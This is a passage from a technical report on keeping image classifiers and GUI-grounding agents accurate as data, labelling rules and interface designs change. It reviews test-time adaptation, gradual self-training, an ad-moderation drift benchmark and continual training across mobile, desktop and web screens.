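A second approach updates the model to make its predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the class probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts the normalisation layers after each batch to lower H. This helps when the model already gives the correct class the highest probability. But entropy is also zero when the model gives every image the same label with full confidence. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) warns that such updates can harm a model when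 batches are small or class proportions keep changing.

The third approach, used by a method called T3A, keeps the backbone fixed and moves the class averages. When the model labels a new image, the average for that class shifts towards the image's embedding. This resembles the running averages of the previous section, but uses the model's own guesses instead of human labels.

### STAD step by step

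Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, add an explicit model of how classes move over time. Their method, STAD, treats the true position of each class as a hidden state that it estimates from the images:

1. The frozen backbone turns each new image into an embedding h, scaled to length 1 so that only its direction matters.
2. Each class has a prototype w, which is also a direction. The first prototypes come from the original classifier layer.
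3. STAD assumes that each prototype is still close to its direction in the previous period. One number controls how close.
4. It also assumes that each new embedding lies near one of the prototypes, with a probability density proportional to exp(κwᵀh). Here wᵀh is the cosine of the angle between them, and a larger κ means tighter clusters.
5. It calculates how probable each class is for each image, moves the prototypes towards the images that probably belong to them, and re-estimates the class shares and the spread.
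6. The new prototypes replace the classifier's weights, and the model uses them to label the images.

Suppose an embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the button prototype and 0.6 to the text prototype. With κ = 10 and equal class shares, the probability of "button" is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) = 88%. The image therefore influences mainly the button prototype and, slightly, the text prototype.

Step 3 is essential. When Schirmer and colleagues removed it, accuracy on later yearbook portraits fell from 85.5% to 61.0%, far below the unadapted model's accuracy.

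For this test they trained a network on portraits from 1930 to 1969 and adapted it on those from 1970 to 2013. They also used EVIS (evolving image search), a set of 57,600 Google search images of ten kinds of electronic products and vehicles, arranged by upload date. They trained on the images from 2009 to 2011 and tested on those from 2012 to 2020. The images arrived either with the classes evenly mixed or sorted by class, in long runs with the same label.

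| Method | Yearbook, mixed (%) | Yearbook, sorted (%) | EVIS, mixed (%) | EVIS, sorted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.3 | 81.3 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| New normalisation statistics | 84.5 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 14.5 |
| TENT | 84.5 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 14.5 |
| T3A | 83.5 | 83.5 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| LAME | 81.6 | 82.7 | 56.7 | 69.4 |
| STAD | 85.5 | 84.5 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| STAD, Gaussian version | 86.2 | 84.7 | not tested | not tested |

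On the portraits, STAD gained 3 to 5 points, and about 10 in some years of the 1980s. On EVIS, which is much closer to product redesign, it gained 0.1 points with mixed classes, less than the variation between training runs. Normalisation and TENT lost almost 11 points there, and with sorted classes their accuracy was close to chance.

The large gains on sorted EVIS images are weak evidence that a method can handle new designs. LAME, which did best, only adjusts the predictions within a batch so that similar images get similar labels. This adjustment is enough to raise accuracy when neighbouring images nearly always share a class. Users of an interface model may well submit screens in runs of the same class, but LAME would help just as much if no design had changed.

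Accuracy on artificially damaged images is also a poor guide to accuracy under natural shifts. On small photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults, TENT raised accuracy from 73.5% to 87.6% and STAD only to 77.0%, but STAD did better than TENT on EVIS. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* similarly found that normalisation updates worked well on damaged images, while light updates of class averages did better on natural shifts. Schirmer and colleagues also tried many settings for each competing method and reported the best, but a team without labels would have to choose settings without being able to measure their accuracy.

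### Newer tests on dated images

*BayesTTA* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted CLIP to the yearbook portraits year by year, tracking the average and spread of each class and adjusting the normalisation layers. CLIP can compare an image with class names in a sentence such as "a photo of a…", so it needs no classifier trained on old portraits. Adaptation raised accuracy on the portraits from 95.8% to 96.3% with CLIP's larger backbone, and from 90.6% to 91.7% with the smaller one.

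The possible losses were much larger. When TENT kept updating the smaller model through the decades, average accuracy fell to 53.3%, though the larger model was not harmed. Resetting the smaller model to its original weights along the way prevented the drop but left accuracy at 90.7%, almost where it began. On satellite images from 2002 to 2017, continuous TENT updates cut the larger model's accuracy from 20.2% to 3.6%, while BayesTTA raised it to 23.6%. A team that tries test-time adaptation should therefore keep the original model running beside the adapted one and compare both on a few labelled images.

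Comparing an old model with a newly trained one shows how much accuracy adaptation could recover at best. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) divide an old model's accuracy on a given year's data by that of a model trained on that year. If the old model scores 72% and the new one 80%, the ratio is 0.9, and only 8 of the old model's 28 percentage points of error come from its age. The researchers suspect that later portraits are inherently harder to classify, because the embeddings of the two classes overlap more with each decade.

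But an outdated backbone could cause the same overlap, and the network that Yao and colleagues trained on all years still reached 94.6% on the later portraits. The better version of STAD closed a little over a third of the gap to that score without any labels.

*Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 11.34%, with class-average methods doing best when the datasets differed most. It tests natural differences between datasets, not changes over time. None of these studies adapted an interface model to dated screenshots.

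### Gradual self-training and its errors

In self-training, a model labels new images and then trains on its own labels. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proposed doing this in small steps through time. If h_{t−1} is the current model and S_t the unlabelled images of the next period, the next model is

h_t = the model f with the smallest Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)) over all x in S_t,

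where ℓ is the training loss.

Small steps matter because the old model has to label most of the next images correctly. In a simple example, buttons have a contrast of 10 and text panels a contrast of 6, no element differs from its class value by more than 0.5, and the model separates the classes with a threshold of 8. Each year both classes lose one unit of contrast. After one year they are at 9 and 5, so the old threshold still separates them, and training on the resulting labels moves it to 7. After four such steps the threshold is 4, halfway between buttons at 6 and panels at 2. A model that went directly to the fourth year would still use a threshold of 8, label every element a text panel, and train on those wrong labels.

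According to *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), the stepwise method beat ordinary self-training on several synthetic and real datasets. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out that large gaps between periods make the labels less accurate, as in the example. But smaller gaps mean more rounds, and errors from one round can carry over to the next. If 95% of the labels are correct at first and each round makes 2% of the correct ones wrong, about 78% are correct after ten rounds (0.95 × 0.98¹⁰).

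*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes a variant that labels one batch, updates the model, and then labels the next. If the early labels are good, a better-adapted model labels the later batches, but errors in the early labels can make the later labels worse.

A more basic obstacle for interfaces is that the method needs the design to change gradually (incremental drift). Releasing a finished redesign in stages produces no intermediate screens, so the model must adapt to the whole change at once. In that case, a few dozen human labels are a safer start than thousands generated by the model.

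### When reviewers change the rules

If the rule changes, unlabelled images may look exactly as before and give no sign of the change. Adapting to them could even do harm, because all the methods above rely on the model's existing answers, some of which are now wrong.

*AdDriftBench* (Song, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of drift on 3,480 advertisements from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Advertisers keep altering their videos to get past review, for instance by moving forbidden footage into a small inset picture. The benchmark calls this data drift, which is mostly appearance drift in this report's terms. Reviewers also tighten their rules, so that an alcohol advertisement without a warning, once acceptable, becomes a violation. The benchmark calls this label drift, which in this report's terms is label-rule drift rather than label shift.

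Song and colleagues deliberately chose hard videos. They started with 30,000, removed near-duplicates, and used a small model to pick out those it got wrong or had low confidence on. Six trained reviewers then checked all 3,480 videos in the final selection.

The data drift test uses 2,280 videos from August 2024 to March 2025, covering 12 kinds of violation as well as acceptable advertisements. In the label drift test, each model judged another 1,200 videos twice, once with lenient written rules and once with strict ones. The sample instructions list three kinds of violation under the lenient rules and ten under the strict ones. The table gives F1 scores for 6 of the 16 open vision-language models.

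| Model | Data drift, average of 8 months | Lenient rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The monthly scores vary widely but don't fall steadily. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 0.26 in the first month and 0.52 in the last. Nobody had trained these models on Kuaishou's earlier advertisements, so there is no training date from which to measure ageing. The mix of violations also varied, because each month's test excluded categories with fewer than 30 videos that month. A small model that Song and colleagues trained on advertisements from before October 2024 gives better evidence of drift, because it gradually lost accuracy in the following months.

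They conclude that the stricter rules made nearly all models worse. F1 fell for 10 of the 16, and much of that fall occurred because fewer videos were acceptable under the strict rules. The results divide the 1,200 videos into 12 groups. Under the lenient rules, LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right on almost every video in nine groups and almost none in the other three. Under the strict rules, it was right on every video in two groups and none in the other ten. A model that calls every video acceptable would produce this pattern. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.17 because there were fewer acceptable videos, not because it followed one set of rules better than the other.

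By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to flag videos as violations. It correctly classified only about 41% of the videos as acceptable in the nine groups that the lenient rules apparently allow, and 21% and 1% in the two groups that remain acceptable under strict rules. Its higher score under strict rules is therefore due in large part to this tendency, because most videos in that set are violations.

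### Changing only the affected decisions

SemReWrite, the method of Lamaakal and colleagues from August 2026, combines a new written definition with a few relabelled images. It uses CLIP, whose text encoder turns definitions into embeddings that are comparable with those of images. The update has four parts:

1. **Compare the definitions.** The difference between the old and new text embeddings of a class represents the change in its meaning.
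2. **Find the affected images.** For each image, the method compares the class probabilities under the old and new texts. A small classifier trained on the relabelled images gives a second estimate. A weighted average of the two is the image's rewrite score a, between 0 and 1.
3. **Change their embeddings.** The new embedding is h + aUVᵀh, rescaled to length 1, where U and V are small trainable matrices much like those in LoRA. An image with a = 0 keeps its old embedding.
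4. **Train with opposing goals.** One part of the loss rewards the new labels and another lowers the probability of outdated ones. A third keeps the old answers on images with low rewrite scores, but only for classes whose definitions have not changed.

Two measures separate success from damage. Rewrite accuracy is the share of right answers on images whose correct label changed, and preservation accuracy is the share on all other images. These are the results with four relabelled images per changed class:

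| Update | Rewrite accuracy (%) | Preservation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 94.2 |
| New definitions only | 65.8 | 92.5 |
| Replay of old examples | 78.4 | 91.0 |
| LoRA | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 84.7 | 80.1 |
| SemReWrite | 88.9 | 93.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning learned the new rule but damaged decisions that should have stayed the same, and more labels increased the damage. With 16 images per changed class instead of one, its rewrite accuracy rose from 74.2% to 90.1%, but preservation fell from 84.8% to 74.2%. Replay kept more of the outdated answers, so a method meant to prevent forgetting can hinder an update when part of the old knowledge is wrong.

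Lamaakal and colleagues created the rule changes themselves from the labels of existing datasets. For example, they split "vehicle" into "car" and "truck", or changed which features of a bird decide its class. Every image therefore has a known label under both rules, and the definitions are clear. Regulators' revisions are seldom this clear. When Lamaakal and colleagues left important information out of the definitions, rewrite accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 77.6%.

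Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The unchanged model scores 51.6% on images whose labels changed, although it should be right only on those it previously got wrong. In a test that combined new rules with a switch from photographs to sketches, SemReWrite scored 71.9% on affected images, 76.4% on the rest, and 77.4% overall. The overall score is a weighted average of the other two, so it cannot exceed both unless the scores come from different test images. Measuring rewriting and preservation separately is still sound, but the size of SemReWrite's advantage needs an independent check.

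### Whether a new written rule is enough

A model that takes instructions may not need retraining, since its operator can replace the old rule in the prompt. In the SemReWrite experiments, new definitions alone raised rewrite accuracy by 14 points and lowered preservation by less than 2 points, without new labels. In AdDriftBench, larger Qwen2.5-VL models did better under the strict rules than smaller ones.

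The same experiments count against the strong form of the claim. With new text, rewrite accuracy was 18 points lower than with LoRA using four labelled images per class. That comparison is a little unfair, because CLIP matches images with descriptions and cannot work through an instruction. The AdDriftBench models can, but they still tended to be lenient or strict regardless of the rule they were given. Newer models may follow such rules much better, since those tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and Song and colleagues tested no commercial models.

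No wording can supply facts that the image lacks. Lamaakal and colleagues mention commercial and private vehicles that differ only in their registration. In deceptive design, a message that only two rooms are left is misleading if there are fifty, but the screenshot looks the same whether or not the message is true. The model would need data on available rooms as well as a rule.

A new written rule is still the easiest update to try first. A team can test it by labelling about 100 screens that the revision affects and 100 that it should not affect, then running the model on both sets with the old and the new instruction. At 80% accuracy, 100 screens give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to show whether the model is ignoring the new rule or has started flagging everything. If accuracy on the affected screens stays low, the team can add some labelled examples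 to the prompt or fine-tune on them, then measure the result on screens not used in either step.

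## Moving a model between mobile, desktop and web interfaces

A company may train a button detector on phone screens and later need it for web pages or desktop software. As in a large redesign, buttons, menus and text fields keep their meaning but look different (appearance drift), and some become more or less common. Unlike a redesign, a new platform does not replace the old one, so the model must keep working on both. A team can also collect and label desktop screens in advance, which is impossible for designs that don't exist yet.

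### What differs between platforms

Web pages hold more elements than phone screens. *WebUI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counted about 60 elements on an average web page, 30 of them visible without scrolling, compared with an earlier estimate of 25 for a mobile app screen. Part of the difference comes from browsers splitting formatted text into several elements. Phone apps usually hide their menus behind a three-line icon, while desktop programs have room for a navigation bar.

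Desktop monitors also have more pixels. A 40-by-40-pixel icon covers 0.08% of a 1920-by-1080 screen but 0.01% of a 5120-by-2880 screen. If a model shrinks the larger screenshot to a width of 1920 pixels, the icon is only 15 pixels wide.

These differences matter most for grounding, or finding the screen location an instruction refers to. Given "search for a new game", a GUI agent must return the coordinates of the search field, and its answer is correct if the point lies inside the field's bounding box. The ScreenSpot benchmarks test this skill, with versions 1 and 2 covering mobile, desktop and web screens. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), version 2 has 1,269 tasks and corrects labelling errors in version 1, while ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,555 tasks on screens of up to 5120 by 2880 pixels.

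The same model can do much better on one platform than on another. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) reports two scores per platform for GUI-Actor-7B. The higher score is 94% on iOS, 90% on the web, 81% on Windows and 65% on Linux. The lower score falls in the same order, from 83% on iOS to 42% on Linux. The tasks also differ between platforms, so these gaps do not measure the effect of the interface alone.

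### Labels from web pages for mobile screens

In 2023, Wu, Wang and colleagues used web pages to make up for a shortage of labelled phone screens. Browsers build an accessibility tree for each page, which lists its elements for screen readers, so a program can label web pages automatically. Their crawler collected 400,000 pages in three months for about 500 dollars and captured them at up to six screen sizes. An earlier estimate put the cost of 72,000 app screens at 20,000 dollars, over 200 times as much per screen. A team could afford to repeat such a crawl every year to keep up with new designs.

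For element detection, both web pages and mobile screens had labels. The researchers trained a detector on web pages, replaced its classifier layer and fine-tuned it on 4,800 labelled screenshots, including Android and iOS apps. The mAP was 77.4% without web pages, 78.8% with 7,000 and 81.2% with 350,000. The best result is 13.8 points higher than an older detector's, but 10 of those points come from the newer architecture. A set of 7,000 pages chosen for balanced classes and fewer visual defects gave 79.6%, slightly more than 70,000 random pages.

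Only the mobile screens had labels for screen type, such as login page. The researchers therefore used self-training on the web pages, adding only the model's most confident labels to the original ones. Accuracy across 20 types rose from 47.4% to 52.6%. The test set had only about 220 screens, so the gain is about 12 screens and may be partly due to chance.

The third task was to decide whether two screenshots show the same screen in different states. Only the web pages had labels for this task, which came from their URLs. The researchers added a second network to predict from an embedding whether a screenshot came from the web or a phone. They trained the main network to make this prediction as hard as possible, so that its embeddings would contain less information about the platform. F1 was 0.95 with this step and 0.96 without it. Both scores come from pairs of web pages, so they do not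 measure how well the model works on phones.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Newer research starts from vision-language models that already have some grounding skill. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a labelled answer, such as the coordinates of the right button. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

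A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same instruction. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four predicted boxes earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then raises the probability of the first box and lowers that of the last. A KL divergence penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a reference copy.

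Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model an answer it would never have produced by itself. That makes learning fast, but it may require large changes to the weights, which can damage older skills. Reinforcement fine-tuning mostly shifts probability between answers the model already gives, so it tends to disturb those skills less. But if all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

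### From mobile to desktop to web

In *Continual GUI Agents*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mobile, then desktop, then web interfaces, and tested it on all three after each stage. Their method, GUI-AiF, adds two rewards for varied predictions to keep the model from settling on the positions and sizes typical of one platform.

The first reward is the spread of the centres c of the N predicted boxes around their average c̄:

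R_p = (1/N) Σ |cᵢ − c̄|².

Four centres at the same height, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the screen width, give (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) / 4 = 0.05. If all four coincide, the reward is zero.

The second reward treats each box as a bell-shaped distribution, with its mean μ at the centre and a covariance matrix S that depends on the box's width and height. It averages a distance D over all pairs of boxes:

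R_r = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ D(i,j) over all pairs i < j,

D(i,j) = ⅛ (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ S̄⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ) + ½ ln( det S̄ / √(det Sᵢ det Sⱼ) ),

where S̄ is the average of Sᵢ and Sⱼ. The first term grows as the boxes move apart relative to their size, and the second as their sizes or shapes differ more. GUI-AiF adds the weighted sum αR_p + γR_r to the advantage of each answer.

Neither reward depends on whether any of the boxes is right. Only the accuracy rewards and the KL penalty stop the model from scattering its answers. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, final accuracy on ScreenSpot version 1 fell from 81.7% to 77.1%.

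The table shows average accuracy on that benchmark. Every method started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights. The two GUI-AiF rows apparently correspond to different sets of accuracy rewards, SE-GUI and GUI-G².

| Fine-tuning method | After mobile (%) | After desktop (%) | After web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, SeeClick | 42.3 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Supervised, GUI-Actor | 61.0 | 76.9 | 75.0 |
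| Reinforcement, SE-GUI rewards | 71.4 | 74.4 | 76.1 |
| The same with GUI-AiF | 76.6 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Reinforcement, GUI-G² rewards | 72.2 | 74.8 | 77.1 |
| The same with GUI-AiF | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.7 |

The untuned model's six published scores average 73.9%, although the paper reports 72.1%. Three stages of training with GUI-AiF therefore gained between 5 and 8 points. The paper's "upper bounds" of up to 92% come from other training runs that used more data and, in some cases, larger models.

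Supervised training with the SeeClick method made the model worse. After the mobile stage, it found only 52.7% of text targets on mobile screens, compared with 90.2% for the untuned model. Forgetting other platforms cannot explain this loss, because it occurred on the platform the model had just trained on. A team should therefore include the untuned model in every comparison, or it may mistake recovery from such damage for progress.

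GUI-AiF led the GUI-G² rewards alone by 5.9 points after the mobile stage, before any change of platform, and by 4.6 points at the end. Much of the early lead came from platforms the model had not yet trained on. Mobile training with GUI-G² rewards lowered accuracy on web text from 80.9% to 72.6%, while with GUI-AiF it was 81.6%. The added rewards seem to limit the harm that mobile training does to accuracy on other platforms, but they do not make each later move more successful.

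Joint training on all three platforms with GUI-AiF reached 81.1%, about the same as training on them one after another, so there is little forgetting for any method to prevent. A team that has data for all its platforms can train on them together.

The reason for the gain is also unclear. Final accuracy was 77.1% with neither added reward, 76.9% with only the first and 76.4% with only the second, yet the two together add 4.6 points.

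### What GUI-AC changes

*GUI-AC* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the GUI-G² accuracy rewards without a bonus for scattered answers, and instead changes how strongly the model learns from two kinds of answer. Confident mistakes have an above-average probability but a below-average reward, as when a model clicks where the button would be on a phone. Rare successes have a low probability but a high reward, and contain the most information about the new platform.

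The size of both changes depends on p, the share of answers that earn at least 60% of the maximum reward. For a confident mistake, GUI-AC multiplies the negative advantage by 1 + 0.2(1 − p). For a rare success, it loosens a limit called clipping. GRPO normally stops pushing up the probability of a token, a small piece of the written answer, once it has risen by 20% in an update. GUI-AC raises this limit to

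20% × (1 + 3(1 − p)).

If one answer in four is good, p is 0.25 and the limit is 65%. Training can then push a token's probability from 5% to 8.25%, instead of 6%.

Starting from the same base model, GUI-AC scored 80.7%, 82.7% and 84.0% on ScreenSpot version 1 after the three stages. Over three runs, its final score averaged 84.1%, compared with 81.6% for GUI-AiF, a gap several times larger than the variation between runs. GUI-AC also scored higher when the platforms were in reverse order (81.9% against 79.2%).

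GUI-AC's lead over GUI-AiF was again largest after the mobile stage, at 2.6 points, and was 2.3 points at the end. GUI-AC therefore looks like a better way to train for grounding in general, but it doesn't seem to have a particular advantage in moving between platforms. The later stages are harder to compare because the two papers list different training sets for desktop and web screens.

### Higher resolutions

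Both research groups also trained models in two stages, first on web and desktop screens of about 1080p and then on screens of up to 4K, and tested them on ScreenSpot-Pro. The untuned model averaged 14.6% across the benchmark's 12 published scores. After both stages, the average was 16.7% with the GUI-G² rewards alone, 19.0% with GUI-AiF and 23.1% with GUI-AC.

Zooming in on the relevant region of a screenshot helps more. *DRS-GUI* (2026) describes a method that searches for that region, and it reached 28.7% with the same 3-billion-weight model and no retraining. The averages may weight categories of software differently, but a team whose model must find tiny targets on large screens should try cropping before collecting new training data.

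Larger and newer models start with much higher accuracy on ordinary screens. *GlassGround* (November 2026), a test with 3,250 tasks on iOS and Android screens, reports 95.2% for the open model GUI-Owl-1.5-32B. Both earlier papers list 18.8% for GPT-4o on ScreenSpot, but that model dates from 2024 and its score is no guide to current commercial models. Resolution still matters, since GUI-Owl's accuracy fell to 83.7% on resized copies of the same screens. Extra image processing at the time of use raised it to 90.8%, again without retraining.

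### Learning one kind of app after another

Forgetting is easier to see in *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sorted 89 Android apps into seven categories, such as shopping, travel and education, and trained a model on one category at a time without access to earlier data. From a screenshot and an instruction, the model had to choose the next action. If A(n,k) is accuracy on category k after training on category n, and N is the number of categories, the forgetting measure is

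F = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (A(N,k) − A(k,k)) over k = 1, …, N − 1.

Negative values mean forgetting. If accuracy on shopping apps is 84% just after the model trains on them and 78% at the end, shopping contributes −6 to the sum.

CGL combines the two kinds of fine-tuning. The model first gives eight answers. If none earns the full reward, CGL adds a supervised update from the labelled action so the model can still learn. CGL gives these updates the most weight early in each category and less as the model becomes more certain.

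The two kinds of update can pull the weights in opposite directions. Let g_s be the gradient of the supervised loss and g_r that of the reinforcement loss. If their dot product is negative, CGL replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

With g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−2, 3), the dot product is −2, and the formula gives (0, 3). This removes the part of g_s that opposes the reinforcement learning gradient, g_r, and keeps the rest. But both gradients come from the new category, so the formula protects old skills only indirectly, to the extent that reinforcement updates do little harm to them.

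The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A whole task counts as correct only if every step is right.

| Training | Steps correct (%) | Whole tasks correct (%) | Forgetting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 1.9 | |
| Supervised | 76.9 | 23.5 | −5.73 |
| Supervised with KL penalty | 80.8 | 34.7 | −1.01 |
| Reinforcement (GRPO) | 81.5 | 36.8 | −0.62 |
| CGL | 82.3 | 38.0 | −0.02 |
| Supervised, all categories together | 83.5 | 41.7 | |

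Supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, but adding a KL penalty alone closed 3.9 points of its 5.4-point gap with CGL. A team that already uses supervised training can add this penalty with little effort. Removing conflicting gradients made a smaller difference, raising step accuracy from 81.9% to 82.1% in a version of CGL without the changing weight on supervised updates.

A model can have a forgetting measure near zero and still perform poorly. One competing method scored slightly better than GRPO on this measure (−0.58 against −0.62) but got about one percentage point fewer steps right. Even CGL completed only 38% of whole tasks, about the rate expected if each task had five independent steps at 82% accuracy. Training on all categories together worked better than CGL, so CGL is mainly useful when the old data are no longer available.

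### Tests on redesigned and updated software

The main limit of this research is that its sequences don't follow designs as they change over time. The platforms in the GUI-AiF and GUI-AC experiments exist at the same time, and no app in CGL's benchmark appears in more than one category, although Yao, Huang and colleagues present the benchmark as simulating software versions. Liu and colleagues list app updates, dark mode and changes of language among the shifts they did not test. More generally, *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that studies of robustness to interface changes have focused on artificial or temporary ones.

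In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) come closer to testing the effect of design changes over time. They built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, five of them modelled on successive eras of web design, and gave agents the same tasks on each. The success rate of Qwen-3 VL 8B varied much more across designs when it used screenshots with marked elements (2.6% to 21.4%) than when it read the page's accessibility tree (19.4% to 27.5%).

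Ishmam and Marino also fine-tuned a smaller, text-only model, Qwen-3 4B. Version 5 represents current web design, and version 6 is a plain interface.

| Trained on | Version 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

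Training on the oldest design raised success on that design by one percentage point but lowered it on the current one from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training on five versions also improved success on an unseen sixth. But that training set had about five times as many examples, so the variety of designs may account for only part of the gain. The sites are also reconstructions, and the success rates are far below the 97% that people achieved.

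App updates can make an agent's stored experience outdated even if its weights still work. Wu, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *REBASE*, tested two releases each of nine Android apps, using an agent that runs a small model on the device and reuses recorded sequences of actions. On the new releases, the agent completed 47.7% of tasks without recordings and 37.6% with recordings from the old release. In 62% of cases where the update broke a recorded step, the agent still found an element to act on, so it continued along the wrong path and detected the problem about three steps later.

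The researchers chose releases that changed at least one recorded path, so the loss from a typical update is probably smaller. Re-recording or repairing the paths solved most of the problem. With repairs from a stronger cloud model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, success rose to 93.8%. An agent that relied entirely on that model completed 97.5% of the tasks on the new releases. For apps like these, a stronger general model may remove most of the need to adapt to each update, but using one means sending many more screenshots to the cloud.

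Updates can also make software easier for agents. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave two language models the same tasks on four releases of six desktop programs. The models succeeded more often on the newest release than on the oldest in all 12 comparisons. In the mapping program QGIS, one model's success rate rose from 33% to 65%, partly because newer releases offer single commands for jobs that used to take many steps. The agents used programming interfaces instead of screenshots, so these results do not show whether the newer screens are easier to read.

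None of these experiments trains a screenshot model on one release of an app and tests it on the next. Such a test could use the archive of old releases kept by F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. The updates for REBASE came from this archive. If screens from both releases were labelled by the same rules, they would form matched pairs like those from the MUD study.
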